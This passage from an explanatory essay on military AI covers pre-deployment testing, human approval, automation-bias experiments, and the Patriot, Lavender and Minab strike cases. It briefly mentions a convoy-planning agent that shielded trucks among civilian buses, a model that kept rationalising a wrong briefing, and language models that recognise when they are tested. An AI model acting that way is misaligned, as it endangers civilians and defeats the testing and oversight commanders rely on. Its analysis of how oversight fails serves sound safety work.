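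Mistakes are harder to correct when a system acts quickly and the harm is irreversible. Anthropic's runs were slow by military standards, at roughly 10 to 34 hours each, yet nobody stopped them in time. The company found the January incident only in August. It could still notify the organisations affected, and a firm with good backups can restore deleted records. If a planning agent fired real artillery during an exercise, a warning months later would not help the people it hit.

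Armies also have some advantages over civilian users because they write down much of how they want things done. FitzGerald and colleagues could take the correct answers for their military tests from official doctrine, whereas a company has no agreed manual for good advice to the public. Written policy may also influence models directly. In a sample that Jensen and colleagues examined closely, a quarter of the responses advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. However, an enemy can also read published policy, just as it can read a published goal function.

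Armies could try models out in training exercises, which can't reproduce a real enemy but can reveal a bad instruction before anyone gets hurt. Armies already practise regularly with realistic problems, and their wargames usually end with a debrief in which players explain their decisions. Officers could work through a crisis before a model advises on the same one. That would provide the human comparison that Jensen and colleagues lacked, and the officers could point out what the model's advice had left out.

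A clear chain of command helps with questions of authority. Rules of engagement already specify who may attack what, which Claude's instructions left out. Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorisation suggests that some models would take such a limit into account. A soldier who is unsure can ask a superior, and an agent on the supply road could similarly have a standing order to stop and call the duty officer whenever its surroundings don't match its briefing. Such an order might have helped the early Opus 4.6, which had no way to abort its task. It would probably have helped Mythos 5 less, since that model kept finding reasons to believe its briefing was right.

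## What testing and human approval can correct

A standing order to call the duty officer helps only if the officer can work out what has gone wrong. People can try to catch a faulty specification by testing the system before anyone relies on it and by reviewing its decisions while it is in use. How well each check works depends on the fault.

| Fault | Tests before use | Human approval during use |
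|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Catch it if testers score results by the commander's purpose and not by the system's own measure | Catches a plan that looks bad, but easily misses a bias spread over hundreds of acceptable ones |
| Right objective, wrongly learned | Catch it if they include conditions missing from the training data | Catches it if the reviewer knows the local conditions |
| Misread situation | Show roughly how often it happens, but not when it will | Catches it if the reviewer has a separate source |
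| Enemy interference | Catch the tricks that testers think of | Catches it if the enemy hasn't fooled the reviewer too |

Once the battalion's targeting software had learned to nominate only parked supply trucks, it would still pass a test that counted confirmed targets. An officer approving its nominations might also miss the fault, because every truck is a real enemy vehicle and the more valuable rocket launchers never appear on the list.

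### What a passed test proves

Testers first need to write down the conditions in which the system has to work. Makers of self-driving cars call these conditions the *operational design domain*. For a system that plans convoys, the conditions might include a particular road and its two bridges, up to ten centimetres of snow, radio contact at least once an hour, and ambushes with rifles and mortars but not drones. The testers then try cases throughout that range and some beyond it.

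A system's accuracy can vary widely with conditions, which an average score doesn't show. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then, but testing it only on clear days would have missed that drop.

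Armed forces usually rate new equipment by *technology readiness level*, on a scale from 1 (someone has observed the basic principles) to 9 (the system has succeeded in operations). In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) object that this scale was designed mainly for hardware. An AI model could reach level 7, as a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose adding five criteria, each with a minimum standard: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness.

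Browne and Bailey use "alignment" to mean how well a system's objectives, behaviour and outputs match its commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement. A loitering munition, for example, should respect no-strike zones and ceasefires. Testers would put the system through many scenarios, and it would fail if it ever took or recommended a forbidden action. Browne and Bailey accept that complete assurance is arguably impossible, so they suggest a threshold, such as extensive testing in which the system never violates certain constraints.

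This would be an improvement, since the ordinary scale doesn't cover objectives. But the suggested threshold covers only the constraints someone has listed. The convoy agent that hid its trucks among families' buses would pass unless a tester had thought of that tactic. To test the objective itself, an army could give the planner fifty realistic convoy problems and have officers who know the convoys' purpose judge each plan as a whole.

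A clean test record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a system fails each test independently with probability p, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, the true failure rate could therefore still plausibly be as high as 1%, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1%. Over 10,000 decisions in a campaign, the first rate would mean about 100 failures and the second about 10.

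Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Ten thousand test convoys in summer show little about how a system will handle ice, and an enemy will look for conditions that nobody tested. Recent language models often recognise when they are being tested, so their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. Browne and Bailey also warn that a system may become "un-ready" after deployment if someone retrains it or its performance drifts. A pass should therefore apply only to the version of the software that was tested, in the conditions the tests covered.

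Browne and Bailey think an AI system may need testing in thousands of simulated sorties. Testing on that scale is slow and expensive, but they favour caution because misalignment could be catastrophic. In his January memorandum, Hegseth instead treated delay as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. The right balance depends on the system. A program that drafts supply requests can start work after modest testing, because a clerk can correct its mistakes the next day.

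### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers can catch some faults that testers missed, because they see the actual case. But approval adds safety only if the reviewer would refuse the bad cases, which takes four things:

- enough time to examine the case
- information that did not come from the system under review
- an understanding of what the system is trying to achieve, and why
- real freedom to refuse.

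An officer who approves 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each. An officer who doesn't know that the software scores night driving as suspicious can't discount that score for a nurse coming home from work. If every refusal requires a written explanation while an approval takes one click, the officer has a reason to approve when in doubt.

Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

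### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid. They told the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97%. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

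Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for a study published in 2024. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers are similar, a one-hour introduction to a targeting system could make them worse reviewers than no introduction would. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

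Colin Holbrook and colleagues made the task more like a drone strike in two experiments published in 2024. Participants briefly saw images, judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their judgement, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

Police and military officers don't always defer to AI. In a 2023 experiment by Friso Selten and colleagues, Dutch police officers tended to trust and follow an AI recommendation when it matched their own professional judgement, and explanations did not raise their trust. This is also a problem for an approval step, because the officer's agreement may add no new evidence. Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at American war colleges in the same period and found that their trust in military AI depended on how it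 would be used and overseen, but a survey can't show how those officers would behave after approving 150 targets in a night.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, and its software classifies them as aircraft or various kinds of missile. It can fire automatically or only on its crew's command.

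On 23 March the software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew believed the missile was coming for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this class of missile were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery was working without its normal link to headquarters.

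On 2 April the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered a battery to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired and hit a US Navy F/A-18. The order led to a launch that the officer had not intended to approve.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach made sense against a heavy missile attack. But in the 2003 Iraq war, allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft per missile, even a rare misclassification was likely to endanger an allied crew. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control.

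It is still hard to say how much each fault mattered. The Tornado's crew might have survived the same misclassification if their identification signal had worked, or if the battery had been able to ask headquarters. The Patriot crew had formal authority to hold fire, but they had little time to decide and almost no information that could have shown the "missile" label on their screen was wrong.

### Target recommendations in Gaza

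The main account of Israel's Lavender system is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. They also said the army approved its use early in the war even though an internal check of a sample had found it wrong about 10% of the time.

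One source said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that rate, reviewing all 37,000 people would take one person about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 people on it would have been marked by mistake. Confirming that the target was a man would catch women the software had wrongly marked as militants, but it would miss nearly all the wrongly marked men.

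The objective may also have been faulty. A source who had worked with the data team said that the term "Hamas operative" was used loosely in the system's training data, which included civil defence workers. If so, a reviewer who confirmed that a man matched the profile would have repeated the mistake.

The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify people as terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the requirements of international law. The disagreement is about what the staff did with the list. Outsiders can't establish how common 20-second reviews were from the accounts of six anonymous officers, and they can't assume that busy staff followed the rule. Without the approval records, they also can't tell which strikes Lavender influenced.

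### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

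The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground there for years. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some analysts noticed, but the main targeting database still listed the site as military. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, also describes an analyst's note that others missed and computer systems that did not communicate with each other.

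Bloomberg's sources, who took part in the Pentagon's internal review, said Maven had recommended the site as a target for that day. According to EconoTimes' summary, they also said some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the specialists' role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

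Other officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which probably reflected a common human mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. These accounts are partly compatible, because people had failed to update the database before Maven used it, and Maven could then have passed the mistake on. It is still disputed whether Maven's recommendation made anyone less likely to check.

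Claude's role is also unclear. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. According to Vision of Humanity (2026), Central Command also counted 1,000 targets hit that day, so some accounts may have confused suggestions with strikes. None of these accounts shows that Claude chose the school.

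The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its investigation, but had not done so by late October. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages of a damage assessment pointed to American responsibility within a week. Months later, leaders had still not ordered the usual third stage, a review of the intelligence. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us," according to AP (2026).

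If Bloomberg's account is right, testing Maven only with accurate records would not have revealed this problem. Testers would have had to feed it old records on purpose and see whether the system or its users detected them. Human approval could have caught the error, because intelligence officers are supposed to check older data against newer imagery, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The rush on the first day of the war can't fully explain the missed error. The school had been visible from space for years, and the intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's commands. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 125 analysts one eight-hour day.

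### Whether faster analysis leaves more time for care

The military replies to these concerns that people still make the final decision. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the decision at Minab. Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't independently select or remove targets, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). But Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials have also said Maven identified top-priority targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons. Both statements can be true if commanders approve each strike from a list that the software has shaped.

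The military also values speed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the argument that AI tools can turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". In principle, this could protect civilians, because software can compare a thousand pairs of satellite images without getting tired. After Minab, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven so it can flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The Yeshiva World notes that Maven still can't correct the military's main databases by itself.

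Whether speed improves care depends on what a staff does with the time it saves. Suppose 50 analysts work ten hours each, and preparing a target takes four hours. They can prepare 125 targets a day. If software cuts the preparation to five minutes, they have several choices:

| Targets prepared in a day | Time left to check each one |
|---|---|
| 125 | 3 hours 55 minutes |
| 1,000 | 25 minutes |
| 6,000 | None |

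The software is equally fast in every row. A commander judged by the number of targets struck has a reason to choose the bottom row. Lawfare argues that the American military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, but needs an institutional commitment to do so. The absence of the civilian-harm specialists at Minab supports that view, since no improvement to Maven would have put them back in the process.

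### Matching the human role to the situation

*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five arrangements for human control and what each requires of the people involved. By contrast, a rule that a person must always approve the strike doesn't specify what that person should know.

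| Arrangement | Example | What people need |
|---|---|---|
| One person controls the machine in real time | A small scouting drone | An accurate view of the situation and a working link |
| A team shares real-time control | The Reaper, an armed drone with a pilot, a sensor operator and others | A complete view once they pool what each of them knows |
| Someone gives precise instructions beforehand | The Harpy | The ability to foresee what the machine will meet |
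| Someone gives a goal beforehand | A navigation system given a destination | Foresight, and an understanding of how the system turns goals into actions |
| People and machines work as a team | Two soldiers and two robot dogs searching a house | Justified trust, built up over time |

They advise using the simplest arrangement the task allows. Speed, radio silence, poor communications and large numbers of machines are reasons for an army to move down the table, while danger and unpredictability are reasons to stay near the top. The Harpy searches for no more than about two hours, so its operator has to predict events only over that period. In another of their examples, someone plans a drone's route over a village to avoid the sacred buildings, but the drone meets an unexpected funeral procession. The person may then have lost meaningful control, even though the drone followed its instructions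 exactly.

The fourth arrangement is much harder to control. van Diggelen and colleagues give the fictional "slaughterbot" as an example of a failure. It is a tiny armed drone that receives a picture of a face and hunts for that person. Its operator would have to know how it treats people who look alike, and whether it attacks when bystanders are close. The researchers doubt that any operator could know enough. They also rule out broader goals such as "win-the-battle", which would leave even more to the machine.

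Their advice is least useful when a task is both fast and unpredictable, as in a missile attack on a crowded city. Speed rules out real-time control, and unpredictability makes instructions given beforehand unreliable. They hope that human–machine teams will eventually combine the advantages of the other arrangements, but they consider this infeasible with current AI. Their paper appeared in early 2025, and language models have improved a lot since. But better conversation alone doesn't give a soldier good reason to trust a machine, because on their account such trust takes time working together.

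By this standard, an approving officer in the Minab case would have needed an accurate view of the site, which the targeting database did not provide. The usual reasons for giving up real-time control did not apply to this target, because a building doesn't move and nobody had to approve the target within seconds. Staff could have taken another day to compare the images and left the site off the list until they finished.
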